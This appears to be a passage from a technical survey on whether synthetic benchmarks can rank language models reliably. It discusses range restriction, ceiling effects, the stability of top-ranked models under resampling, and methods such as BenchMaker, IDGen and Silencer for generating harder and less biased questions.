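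Each of these groups covers a narrow range of sizes, so a pool running from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters might still be more varied. But the comparison suggests that differences in training and tuning alone don't spread small models out more than large ones. Yauney and colleagues also looked at 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters. Most scored between 27% and 40%, and 51% of the pairs differed by five points or less. Tests of 25 questions drawn from MMLU-Pro couldn't reliably order pairs that close.

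### One synthetic test for four groups of models

In *Signal and Noise*, researchers gave the same synthetic test to groups of weaker and stronger models. They generated about 30,000 multiple-choice questions with AutoBencher, which uses a strong language model to write questions from Wikipedia articles and filter them for importance, novelty and difficulty. Each group had at least eight openly available models trained with about as much computation as one member of the OLMo 2 family, which ranges from roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters.

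The researchers measured spread as the largest gap between two models in a group, divided by the group's average score. They again measured noise as the variation between late saved versions of the OLMo model, also divided by the average. The table compares AutoBencher with MMLU-Pro, which the same models took.

| Training computation similar to | AutoBencher spread | AutoBencher spread ÷ noise | MMLU-Pro spread | MMLU-Pro spread ÷ noise |
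|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1.5B | 0.264 | 17.6 | 0.246 | 16.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.102 | 11.4 | 0.168 | 17.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.105 | 8.2 | 0.098 | 9.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.050 | 3.7 | 0.136 | 15.0 |

On AutoBencher, the spread in the strongest group was about a fifth of that in the weakest, while the noise was nearly the same (0.015 and 0.014). Dividing the spread by the average score exaggerates the difference, because stronger groups have higher averages. But if the questions have four options, the average can rise at most fourfold from the guessing rate of 25%, so the spread in points must also be smaller in the strongest group.

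The MMLU-Pro results help separate the two explanations. If the stronger models were simply more alike, their spread should have fallen by a similar factor on both tests. It fell by a factor of 1.8 on MMLU-Pro and 5.3 on AutoBencher, so much of the loss on AutoBencher must come from its questions. These factors are rough because the largest gap depends on only two models in each group.

On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions written by people, the spread fell even faster, from 0.411 to 0.064, so the loss isn't limited to synthetic tests. A strong model wrote the synthetic questions, so the experiment can't show what would happen with a weak generator. The models that took the test were probably weaker than the one that wrote it, but the questions were already becoming less able to separate them.

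### Questions that are too hard for small models

The large pool has the wider spread on hard questions. If the item in the first example had a difficulty of 2 instead of −2, the small models would pass it 1.1%, 1.8% and 4.7% of the time, and the large ones 38%, 50% and 62%. The gap between best and worst would be 3.6 points in the small pool and 24.5 in the large one.

Multiple-choice questions make the small models even harder to separate. Suppose the item has four options and a model that doesn't know the answer picks one at random. The small models' chances of passing become 25.8%, 26.3% and 28.6%. The item's variance in this pool is close to 0.2, not far below the maximum, but almost all of it comes from luck. A test of 100 such items has a reliability of 0.07 in the small pool, compared with 0.50 if guessing never succeeds. In the large pool, the reliability with guessing is still 0.71.

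*Signal and Noise* found this pattern in real results. On MATH-500, the weakest group had a spread of 0.49 and a noise of 0.54, so a single model's score varied about as much near the end of its training as scores varied across the whole group. The ratio of spread to noise rose from 0.9 in that group to 4.5 in the next. On MBPP, a set of basic Python programming problems, it rose from 0.9 to 5.1. The researchers also report that their models with up to a billion parameters did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions.

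The small models did differ, but right-or-wrong marking hid the differences. When the researchers instead measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the correct answer, the ratio of spread to noise on Minerva MATH, a set of math problems, rose from 1.9 to 88.6 for models with a billion parameters. Under that measure, models with 150 million parameters ranked in the same order as their billion-parameter versions on 90% of pairs, compared with 51% under right-or-wrong marking. A pool whose scores are bunched at zero may therefore vary in ability as much as one whose scores are spread out.

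### Pools of one size and mixed pools

In *RankLLM*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found both problems in the same set of questions. They collected 30 models' answers to 35,550 questions from six existing benchmarks, including GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU-Pro. For models with more than 50 billion parameters, 58% of the questions were "overly easy", meaning that all those models passed them. Over 30% were "impossible" for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and likewise for models between the two sizes. In the combined pool, less than 3% of questions were at either extreme.

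Part of this improvement is automatic. If all 30 models pass a question, all the large models pass it too, so the combined pool can't have more questions that every model passes than the large pool does. Adding small models gives an easy question some variance, but only by separating small models from each other or from the large ones, and the large models still all pass the same 58% of questions.

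Pools that mix model sizes are more useful for measuring how hard a question is than pools of one size. Zhang and colleagues gave a question a higher difficulty score if models that did well on other questions failed it. They then had 20 people judge which question was harder in each of 70 pairs. Scores from the combined pool agreed with the majority on 90% of the pairs, compared with 39% to 64% for pools of one size. The scoring method also contributed to the high figure, since simply counting how many models failed each question gave 63%.

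### Range restriction

Range restriction, the fall in a correlation among models of similar ability, follows a simple formula. Let r be the correlation between test scores and ability in the full pool. Ability then explains a share r² of the variance in scores, and the remaining 1 − r² is scatter that has nothing to do with ability. Now keep only models of similar strength, so that the standard deviation of ability falls to a fraction u of what it was. The explained variance shrinks to r²u², but the scatter stays the same. The correlation in the narrower pool, r′, is the square root of the explained share:

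r′ = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

| Correlation in the full pool | u = 0.5 | u = 0.3 | u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

If a test's scores have a correlation of 0.95 with ability in a varied pool of models, that correlation falls to 0.67 among models whose abilities have only 30% of the original standard deviation, even though the questions and marking are the same. If scores and abilities are normally distributed, the share of pairs in the right order falls from 90% to about 74%. To reach a correlation of 0.80 in the narrow pool, the test would need one of about 0.98 in the varied pool.

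The formula assumes that an extra unit of ability adds the same number of points everywhere on the scale. On an easy test, it adds fewer points near the top, so the explained variance shrinks by more than u². The leaders on such a test are close in ability and also gain few points from extra ability, so the correlation among them can be well below the values in the table.

### Agreement among the best models

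*Benchmark Meta2 Evaluation* (2024) examined how the choice of models affects agreement between benchmarks. It used more than 40 benchmarks with results for over 200 models, and measured agreement with Kendall's τ. For 20 models chosen at random, τ between Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval, an automatic test of how well models follow instructions, was 0.82. Agreement was lower when the models were neighbours in the ranking, especially in small groups. Within separate tiers of the ranking, the average values were much lower:

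| Tier | Average τ between benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Bottom | just below 0.5 |
| Middle | below 0.2 |
| Top | about 0.3 |

The bottom tier also had clearly the largest standard deviation of scores, as expected if weaker models are easier to tell apart. But the middle tier had the lowest agreement. A ceiling can't easily explain that, because models above that tier still had room to score higher. Close competition within a tier probably explains a large part of it.

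The paper reports that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three models. They may measure different abilities, and three models can come in six different orders, so the disagreement doesn't prove that all the benchmarks are poor. Low reliability can also cause such disagreement. *Benchmark Meta2 Evaluation* recommends using at least ten models and reporting agreement for groups of neighbouring models as well as the whole range.

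A single figure for ranking accuracy can hide a test's failure to separate the strongest models. Suppose a pool has ten small models and five large ones, which form 105 pairs. A synthetic test ranks the small models correctly and puts every large model above them, but orders the large models at random. On average it gets 100 pairs right: all 45 pairs of small models, all 50 mixed pairs and half of the ten pairs of large models. Pairwise accuracy is 95% and τ is 0.90. Most researchers would take that as strong support for the test, although it can't show which of the five large models is best.

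A moderate correlation is even weaker evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks in *benchmark correlations* and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. A synthetic test that has a correlation of 0.7 with its reference therefore agrees with it about as well as a benchmark on another subject would. Much of that agreement may only reflect that stronger models tend to do better at everything.

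A wide spread of scores doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. In *EvalBuilder* (2026), language models built cheaper benchmarks meant to reproduce the results of costly ones. GLM-5.2 built a version of SWE-bench, a test of software repair, that had almost the same spread of scores as the original (a ratio of 0.98) but ordered only 57% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. These benchmarks were especially unreliable for models that weren't involved in building them, so a test that works in one pool needs to be checked again in another.

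### A ranking that failed although the models were far apart

Range restriction can't explain every failure. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) tested systems in which a language model answers questions using passages retrieved from a collection of documents. They used two collections of Wikipedia pages and two of product documents from the software company Pega. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions with answers for each collection, and 94 to 100 human questions per collection served as the reference.

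The first experiment compared four systems that used the same language model but retrieved different amounts of text. The synthetic and human rankings mostly agreed. Across the collections, τ averaged 0.84 with BLEU, a measure of shared wording, and 0.67 with a measure of similarity in meaning. The second experiment kept the retrieval settings fixed and changed the language model. Agreement was often low, and τ was negative for some combinations of collection and measure.

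The five language models ranged widely in general ability, from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o, which was far stronger. The other three were GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. If general ability had decided the scores, at least the top and bottom of the ranking should have carried over. But the task may have narrowed the differences, since a fairly weak model can often copy an answer from a passage it is given. The test was also small. With five models, swapping one pair changes τ by 0.2, and one collection had results for only four models.

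Van Elburg and colleagues suspect that the rankings disagreed because of differences in question type and style. One human question asked how many state parks there are in Virginia, and the reference answer gave different numbers for 1936 and 2016. A synthetic question from the same collection asked which award the actor Ethan Peck won at a film festival in 2009. A model that explains ambiguities well could do better on the first kind of question but not the second. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, wrote the synthetic reference answers, so they may also have favoured its style. Reference answers can't be the only cause, because rankings also disagreed on measures that don't use them.

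The one exception in the first experiment was context precision, which scored whether the system placed the most useful passages first. This exception looks much more like a loss of spread. All four retrieval settings scored highly on the synthetic questions, but the system that retrieved only one passage did clearly worse than the others on most sets of human questions. The average τ for this measure was 0.08. GPT-4o had written each synthetic question from a single document, so one well-chosen passage was usually enough to answer it, whereas people's questions often needed more.

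## When the strongest models stay in order although the full ranking is noisy

A rank correlation can be misleading about how well a test orders the strongest models. In the earlier pool of ten small and five large models, τ was 0.90 although the test ordered the large models at random. A test can also have a low τ and still put the strongest models in the right order. Rank correlation counts every pair of models equally, even though some neighbours in a ranking are far apart in ability and others are almost equal.

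### Twelve models on 500 items

Suppose twelve models take a test of 500 items. The best three have expected scores of 96%, 92% and 88%. The other nine are evenly spaced from 80% to 82%, so adjacent models in that group differ by 0.25 percentage points. If errors are independent, the gap between first and second is 2.7 times its standard error, and the gap between second and third is 2.1 times its standard error. The gap between adjacent models in the group of nine is only a tenth of its standard error.

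| Pairs | Number | Expected number in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Two leaders | 3 | 2.98 |
| A leader and a model from the pack | 27 | 26.99 |
| Two models from the pack | 36 | 22.6 |
| All pairs | 66 | 52.6 |

The expected τ is (52.6 − 13.4)/66, or about 0.6, which most researchers would call moderate at best. Yet the test puts the three leaders first, in the right order, about 97% of the time. Almost all the errors are among the nine packed models, where the test orders only 63% of pairs correctly. Adding items would help very slowly, since it would take about 130,000 items to order two neighbours in the pack correctly 95% of the time.

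Those errors also have little effect. Picking the worst of the nine instead of the best lowers the expected score by two points, while picking the second leader instead of the first lowers it by four.

### Why a ceiling hurts the leaders first

The strongest models stay in order in this example because their scores are far apart. A ceiling tends to remove those gaps, since extra ability adds fewer points near 100%. Variance collapse should therefore disturb the top of a ranking before the middle.

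If twelve models are spaced evenly in ability and have expected scores from 80% to 96%, neighbours differ by 0.16 in ability under an item response model with a discrimination of 1. At the bottom of the ranking, that gap changes the expected score by 2.5 points, and a 500-item test ranks the last two models correctly 84% of the time. At the top, the same gap changes the expected score by 0.7 points, and the test ranks the first two correctly only 70% of the time.

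Making the items easier also makes the ranking of the original twelve models less reliable. If the difficulty of every item falls by 2, the leaders' expected scores become 99.4%, 98.8% and 98.2%. The gap between first and second shrinks from 4 points to 0.6, a factor of 6.6, while the range of the pack shrinks by a factor of 5.2. The best model outscores the second 85% of the time instead of 99.6%, and the second outscores the third 80% of the time instead of 98%.

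A very easy test might still rank the strongest models correctly because their abilities differ widely, because the test includes a few hard questions, or because the models' failures overlap in a particular way.

### What can keep the leaders in order

The strongest models may stay in order because they differ greatly in ability. On 500 equally hard items, two models have a 95% chance of being ordered correctly if the better one leads by about 0.27 in ability when they score around 81%, 0.61 when they score around 97%, and 1.05 when they score around 99%. In the twelve-model example, the best model leads the second by 0.74, about 45 times the average gap between neighbours in the pack. Such a lead is plausible when one developer has just released a much stronger model, but less plausible when several developers release similar models within weeks of each other.

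A small number of hard items can also be enough to put the strongest models in order. Suppose every model passes 460 of the 500 items, and the three strongest have an 80%, 50% and 20% chance of passing each of the other 40. Their expected scores are all close to the maximum, at 98.4%, 96.0% and 93.6%. Neighbouring models still differ by an expected 12 items, with a standard error of 4, so each pair comes out in the right order over 99% of the time. On FrontierMat, every model got the same score on nearly half of the questions, but the rest clearly separated the two versions of Qwen.

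When a weak model writes the test questions, the order of the strongest models may depend on wrong answer keys, which are common among the few questions they fail.

The strongest models can also stay in order when their failures are nested, meaning that the better model misses only items that the next one also misses. Suppose A fails 5 of 500 items, and B fails the same 5 and 3 more. In a bootstrap, a researcher repeats the following thousands of times: draw 500 items at random from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculate the scores. A leads in 95% of these resamples, ties in 5%, and never trails, because B passes no item that A fails. If A still fails 5 items and B fails 8, but they have no failures in common, A leads in 76% of resamples and trails in 16%.

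Nested failures can also make a small lead look too secure. In the first case, all three disagreements favour A, but three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. The bootstrap can only redraw disagreements already in the test, so it can't produce an item that A would fail and B would pass. Leading in a high percentage of resamples is therefore weak evidence if the lead depends on a handful of items.

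In practice, models' failures overlap but are not fully nested. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compared early and late agents on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench. The average share of tasks solved rose from 40% to 64%, and the average correlation between two agents' patterns of passes and failures rose from 0.43 to 0.55. Two agents that each solve 64% of the tasks with a correlation of 0.55 still disagree on about 104 tasks, 52 in each direction. This overlap makes the difference between their scores about a third less noisy than it would be if their errors were independent, but their order can still easily change.

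### Rankings with stable leaders

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) resampled the tasks of 14 public leaderboards and provides the clearest example of a stable leader near a ceiling. On Tau2 Telecom, which tests customer-service agents on 114 tasks, the leader of seven models scored 98.25% and stayed first in 94.3% of resamples of about 70 tasks each. But it failed only two tasks, so the warning about small numbers applies. The tasks also fall into three types, and when all tasks of one type were allowed to vary together, the share of resamples in which the leader stayed first dropped to 75.5%.

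Such leaders were rare. On 12 of the 14 leaderboards, more than one model was in the top tier because resampling couldn't clearly separate them. The other exception was a combined score from LiveBench. Its leader scored about 78%, far from the ceiling, and stayed first in 99% of resamples. In both cases, the leader's large lead is a better explanation than the easiness of the test.

*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a clear leader among 42 models tested on 899 questions from 261 disciplines. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 49.9% and GPT-5.4 48.6%. In a preliminary analysis, Gemini stayed first in 94% of random samples of half the questions, and the order of the top ten matched the full-test order with an average τ of 0.89. Gemini stayed first in every sample of 90% of the questions, but those samples contain most of the full test.

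The half-size figure, 94%, is more informative. If a sample contains half the questions without repeats, its scores differ from the full test's by about as much as the full test's differ from the models' true scores, so the 94% is a fair guide to how secure Gemini's lead is. Jin and colleagues warn that the test can't reliably separate models less than about two points apart, which includes second and third place. The index shows that a large gap can keep a model in first place. But the leader fails almost half the questions, so the index doesn't show that the gap would remain if the strongest models answered nearly all of them correctly.

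*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) compares two rankings of 12 models. One is based on their forecasts of the effects of changes at simulated bank call centres, such as adding staff or an AI voice agent, and the other on their forecasts for 33 real changes in organisations. Spearman's ρ between the rankings was 0.92, and they ordered 89% of pairs of models alike. The same five models led both rankings and the same three came last, which would happen by chance once in 27,720 times.

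*RehearsalBench* supports the idea that a test can find the top group, but in this case the order within the leading five was less stable than the order among the other seven models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from second place to fifth, which reversed its order with three other leaders. The two rankings agree on 89% of the 66 pairs, so seven pairs differ. At least three of those are among the ten pairs of leaders, which leaves at most four among the 21 pairs of other models. The rankings therefore agree on at most 70% of the leading pairs and at least 81% of the pairs among the other seven.

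Slightly different results could have pushed Sonnet out of the top five, because the models in fourth to eighth place on the real changes scored within 0.2 of each other, from −1.18 to −0.98. The 95% interval for ρ was also wide, from 0.50 to 0.92.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shows a pattern closer to the twelve-model example. Fifteen models summarised EU legal documents with three different prompts. Models moved by up to seven places on the overall score, and τ between prompts averaged 0.68, which means that about 88 of the 105 pairs of models were in the same order under both prompts. Models in the middle of the ranking often swapped places, because their scores were so similar that a change of one or two points could move a model several places. The top and bottom groups stayed apart.

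In the full benchmark of 39 models, the size of the top tier varied widely by task. In summarisation, one model was clearly ahead of the others, although only 18% of pairs of neighbouring models were distinguishable. The top tier had seven models in topic extraction and 16 in question answering.

These tiers held for a fixed set of data. When Dalerci and colleagues ranked the models on public datasets, without the datasets they had built themselves, the new top ten shared seven models with the old one in summarisation and six in question answering. The average overlap by chance would be 2.6. The higher-ranked models moved more than the lower-ranked ones, contrary to the pattern of a stable top and a noisy middle.

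Grading by a language model adds another source of noise. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the answers of ten models ten times on three tests. The top one, top three and top five never changed, even on MT-Bench, where the average grade was 9.58 out of 10, while two models in the middle swapped places between runs. But every run used the same questions and answers. When the analysis also resampled the questions, four to six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were too close to call. With two Claude Sonnet models as judges, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

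None of these cases is a very easy test written by a weak generator. The closest is GPT-4.1 mini's multiple-choice test. Majurski and Matuszek call the resulting ranking odd, but the test's Spearman correlation covers all 13 models, so it can't show whether the strongest ones were ranked correctly.

### Rankings with unstable leaders

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked 4,576 models by their average score on six benchmarks. Sha and Zhao removed one of the six, MMLU-Pro, because it orders models almost exactly as another one does. The τ between the old and new rankings was 0.946, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, though the first-place model fell to fourth.

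The high τ provides almost no information about the order of the leaders, because the 4,576 models form about 10.5 million pairs and the top ten form only 45. Reversing the order of the whole top ten would lower τ by less than 0.00001. At a τ of 0.946, about 280,000 pairs can be in a different order, anywhere in the ranking.

The result here depends more on which skills count, and how much, than on sampling noise. When the researchers gave the six benchmarks random weights, the leader changed in 38% of trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. The model that led under equal weights ranked only 441st on the mathematics benchmark. Similarly, a synthetic test with a different mix of topics from its reference could put a different model first, even if every question were sound and neither test had a ceiling.

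*AI Cartography* (2026) compared models' ranking on a published leaderboard with their ranking by estimated general ability. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. Only one model in the top 1% stayed there, while 64% of those in the bottom 1% did.

Leaders can also be nearly tied. On SWE-bench Verified, two of the 173 entries in *SOTA or Luck?* shared first place with 79.2%, and the third had 78.8%. In resamples, these three came first 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of the time, and 13 entries belonged to the top tier. Picking the highest score also favours models that were lucky on this set of tasks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimate that luck added 0.9 points to each leader's score. Seven of the 13 improvements in the record during 2025 were smaller than that.

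The order of the best models already varied between tests on older leaderboards. *PPLqa* (2024) found an average rank correlation (τ) of 0.43 between four tests for the ten best models, and 0.33 for the four best.

### What a correct order at the top proves

If a researcher already knows which three models lead, a test that orders them at random gets the order right one time in six. With four leaders, the chance is one in 24. A correct order is much stronger evidence if the test also has to pick the leaders from the pool, because a random order of twelve models puts the right three in the right places only once in 1,320 times. Claims about stable leaders often don't make clear whether the test picked the leaders or only ordered them. Such claims are also easy to make after seeing the results, since a researcher can report the top two, three or five, whichever matches.

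The reference is noisy too. Suppose a synthetic test and its reference each have a 70% chance of ordering two close leaders correctly, and their errors are independent. They agree 58% of the time, because both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. So they often disagree even though both are informative, and when they agree, the shared order is still wrong about one time in six. *RehearsalBench* tested whether the models differed at all on the real changes and found p = 0.07, so part of Sonnet's fall may come from noise in the reference.

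Reference rankings based on votes between pairs of models have a related weakness, because a few results can decide first place. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) measured how many results someone would have to alter to change first place. In a set of 109,892 basketball results, 15 to 77 well-chosen changes were enough, depending on the kind of change. Random changes barely moved the overall ranking, so this is mainly a risk of manipulation.

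A generator in the pool may also lead because of self-bias. Suppose the second of the twelve models wrote the test and gained five points on its own items. Its expected score would be 97%, and it would beat the true leader about 80% of the time. It would still look like a stable leader when the items were resampled, because all of them favor it. If it also ranked first in the reference, its lead would seem to confirm that the test works. Leaving the generator out of the ranking is a simple check, although it can't show where the generator belongs.

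### Measures for the top of a ranking

Identifying the best model, finding the top group and ordering that group are different tasks. In the twelve-model example, the best model comes first 99.6% of the time, the three best models take the top three places in some order almost 99% of the time, and they appear in the right order about 97% of the time. A single correlation for the full ranking cannot provide these figures.

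The most direct measure of how reliably a test identifies the best model is how often that model stays first when the researcher resamples the items. A reader choosing a model also needs to know how far the model the test ranks first falls below the best model in reference score. If two leaders are nearly equal, naming the wrong one hardly matters. To assess the lead itself, the researcher needs a paired comparison of the top two models.

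A test of whether two rankings agree on the top group should compare the number of models they both place there with the number expected by chance. Two random top fives from a pool of 12 share about two models, so an overlap of three is weak evidence of agreement. But the cutoff for a group of fixed size may fall between models that are nearly tied, like the fifth and sixth in *RehearsalBench*.

*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) avoids an arbitrary cutoff by defining the top group as every model that isn't statistically distinguishable from the best. It warns that models can look equal because a test lacks statistical power. On a very easy test, the top group could include most of the pool. The group's size also depends on how much certainty the researcher demands. On SWE-bench Verified, the top tier in *SOTA or Luck?* grew from 13 entries to 29 when each entry's range of plausible ranks covered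 99% of resamples instead of 80%.

To measure how well a test orders the strongest models, a researcher can calculate τ or pairwise accuracy for those models alone. The reference ranking should determine which models are included, because choosing the synthetic test's own leaders would favour models that were lucky on it. Ties should count against the test, as they do in *EvalBuilder*, because a test that gives two models the same score hasn't ordered them.

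Some measures cover the full ranking but give more weight to the top. One, from research on search engines, is the average-precision correlation:

τ_AP = (2/(n − 1)) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1, with i running from 2 to n

Here C(i) is the number of models above place i in the synthetic ranking that the reference also ranks above the model in that place. Dividing by i − 1 gives mistakes near the top more weight. In a ranking of 12 models, swapping the first two lowers τ_AP from 1 to 0.82, while swapping the last two lowers it only to 0.98. Ordinary τ falls to 0.97 in both cases.

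In the twelve-model example, τ_AP is about 0.7, compared with 0.6 for τ. It is higher because the top three models are in the correct order, but still well below 1 because of the disorder among the other nine. Researchers who want to know whether the leaders are in the right order therefore have to check them separately.

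## Building and checking questions that separate strong models

Harder questions are the obvious fix for variance collapse, but a generator pushed to write them also writes more broken ones. A fix therefore has to make questions harder while keeping the answer keys correct. Tests of the fix also have to show that it separates the strongest models, not only that scores correlate well across models of widely varying ability.

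### Making one generator write harder questions

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, built BenchMaker, which attempts both with a single model, by default GPT-4o mini. They first confirmed that the generator couldn't set difficulty on request. When it wrote questions in the style of MMLU-Pro at specified difficulty levels, the levels barely correlated with how often a pool of 21 models failed the questions. Asking the generator to rate the difficulty of finished questions raised the correlation only to 0.089. But when it answered its own questions several times, the share of answers that disagreed with the key correlated at 0.415 with the pool's failure rate.

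BenchMaker uses that share as its difficulty label. It gives the generator some of the hardest questions so far and prompts it to write a harder one. As the test grows, BenchMaker also adds instructions, such as requiring more reasoning steps or a less familiar topic. To catch wrong answer keys, the generator checks its work at each step of writing. It then answers the question several times, and if its most common answer differs from the key, it compares the reasoning behind the two and picks one.

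The table shows the effect of adding these parts one after another for mathematics. The key score is o3-mini's grade for the answer keys, adjusted so that the human-written benchmark MATH gets 1.

| Version | Key score | Errors on hardest questions | Correlation with MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.69 | 57% | 0.65 |
| More varied questions | 0.66 | 55% | 0.78 |
| Key checks | 0.99 | 43% | 0.85 |
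| Hard questions as examples | 0.97 | 60% | 0.90 |
| Instructions for difficulty | 0.92 | 65% | 0.93 |

Correcting the answer keys made the hardest questions look easier, because models had been losing points for right answers, but it brought the scores closer to those on MATH. The last two steps made the questions harder and the keys somewhat less accurate, yet agreement with MATH still improved. It isn't surprising that the keys got worse, because BenchMaker's difficulty label, like the reward in *R-Zero*, can't distinguish hard questions from broken ones.

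The researchers read 80 questions themselves and found three with wrong answer keys and three that were confusing, a fault rate of 7.5%. o3-mini flagged only three of those six. One published example describes a man who wins an award and forgets to thank his sister, and asks how she will probably reply to him. All four options congratulate him and mention that she feels overlooked. Choosing between them is a matter of taste, so strong models can disagree on such a question without differing in ability.

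On language understanding, scores on BenchMaker's questions had a Pearson correlation of 0.969 with scores on MMLU-Pro. This is very little evidence that the questions rank the strongest models correctly, because the 21 models tested vary widely in ability. Ten have 7 billion parameters or fewer, while the strongest include DeepSeek-V3. Suppose the ten small models average 30% on both tests and the other eleven average 70%, with a standard deviation of 8 points within each group. Even if BenchMaker's questions ordered the models within each group at random, the correlation would be 0.86. Reaching 0.969 requires some correct ordering within the groups, but most of it could be among the small models. By the formula for range restriction, a correlation of 0.969 in the full pool falls to 0.76 among models with 30% of the pool's spread in ability, even if none of them score near the maximum.

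A high rank correlation doesn't show that a test orders the best models correctly either. BenchMaker's Spearman correlation averaged 0.967 over three subjects. In a pool of 21 models, a test that reversed the order of the best five and ranked the others perfectly would get 0.974. The 65% error rate on the hardest mathematics questions is also an average over the whole pool, so the best models may have answered many of them correctly.

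Wrong answer keys can shrink the measured gap between two models, though Yuan and colleagues argue that they don't affect whether the gap is significant. Suppose a share K of the keys is wrong, and on those questions a model gives the wrong answer marked as correct with probability m. Its expected score is then (1 − K) times its true score, plus Km. Km cancels from the difference between two models only if both have the same m, and even then the expected gap is multiplied by 1 − K. If the weaker model gives those wrong answers more often, wrong keys can cancel most of the better model's lead, as in the earlier example of two models at 99%.

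### Steering towards discrimination

An older system, *IDGen* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2024), was designed specifically to produce questions that separate models. It started from questions written by people and had Hunyuan, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, rewrite them using rules such as forbidding certain words in the answer or adding a variable to a mathematics problem. Two versions of Hunyuan then checked each mathematics question step by step. One draft described a box of 30 balls with a one in four chance of drawing a yellow one, which would require seven and a half yellow balls. Experts judged 64.8% of one set of questions usable. Discarding the questions that failed the check raised that share to 90.0%, and letting the checkers correct faulty questions before discarding the rest raised it to 96.4%.

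To measure discrimination, people graded the models' answers from 0 to 4. For each question, the researchers sorted the models by grade, subtracted the average of the lower half from the average of the upper half, and divided by 4. Because they formed new halves for every question, this index can never be negative. It measures how much the grades differ, not whether the better models earn the higher ones, so a question that only weak models answer well can get an excellent value. Educational testing avoids this problem by grouping test-takers by their scores on the whole test.

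IDGen's questions spread models' scores more widely than questions from an earlier method, Self-Instruct. Experts graded five models on several tests, with scores converted to a 100-point scale. The variance in the models' scores was 3.20 on questions Self-Instruct developed from 175 originals, 7.12 on IDGen's questions from the same originals, and 10.06 on IDGen's questions from harder originals. The standard deviation therefore rose from 1.8 to 3.2 points, partly because the last set started from harder originals.

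An appendix compares generators on a small set of original questions. Of 50 questions by GPT-4 Turbo, 14 had a high index, compared with five by Hunyuan, three by Qwen and one of the originals. Lin and colleagues conclude that a stronger generator may write better questions. If GPT-4 Turbo and Hunyuan were equally good, a gap as wide as 14 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time. In addition, the index counts disagreement of any kind, so the comparison is only moderate evidence that generator strength matters.

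Lin and colleagues found that a model trained on earlier grades predicted question difficulty better than people did. The model sorted questions into easy, medium and hard, and its labels matched the difficulty calculated from real grades 70% of the time, compared with 52% for people who judged the same questions.

### Mixing generators

Neither system addresses self-bias. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured it by dividing a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a comparison group, both on the model's own test and on one written by people. The difference between the two ratios averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

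They then had the model do only one part of the test writing at a time. When a model supplied only the answer keys for human questions, its advantage in mathematics was 0.092. When it supplied only the questions, with another model rewording them and writing the keys, the advantage was 0.025. When it only reworded human questions, the advantage was 0.021. These results suggest that wrong keys were the main cause of the advantage, since a model that makes a mistake while writing a key tends to repeat it when taking the test. The experiment may overstate the effect of wrong keys, because human questions can be harder than those a model would choose to write, and the model may key them less accurately.

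*Silencer* has several generators share their lists of topics, reword one another's questions and reconsider their answer keys after seeing how the others answered. It then combines their questions into one test, giving each generator equal weight at first, and calculates every model's score. Each generator's new weight is the correlation between the models' scores on its questions and their scores on the combined test, with negative values set to nearly zero. The new weights change the combined scores, so the calculation repeats until the weights settle.

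The table gives the correlation with human-written tests when BenchMaker supplied the original questions. The tests stayed the same size throughout.

| Version | Mathematics | Language | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single generators | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Shared topics, rewording, key checks | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Weighted mixture | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

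When a simpler way of writing questions is included, the average rose from 0.655 to 0.833. About 60% of the gain in the table came from mixing generators in equal shares, which doesn't require the weighting. Weighting made almost no difference to the correlation with three generators (0.909 to 0.912), but raised it from 0.937 to 0.955 with seven. The whole procedure uses about 30% more tokens.

*Silencer* gives more weight to generators that agree with the others, whether or not the others are right. If most generators write easy questions and one writes hard ones that change the order of the top models, the hard test will correlate less with the mixture and lose weight. *Silencer* addresses favouritism but does nothing to make questions harder, and o3-mini judged about 11% of the answer keys still wrong after it was applied.

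### Searching for hard material

A question generator can search for difficult material instead of inventing it. In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had a language model divide broad fields such as law and science into about 3,200 narrow topics. For each sample, the model searched the web for a short text on a topic, three systems translated the text, and a Gemini model graded the translations. Difficulty was 100 minus the grade. At every step, the program either tried a new topic or took another sample from the hardest topic so far, up to 25 per topic. It came close to finding the hardest topics with about 6% of the work of testing everything.

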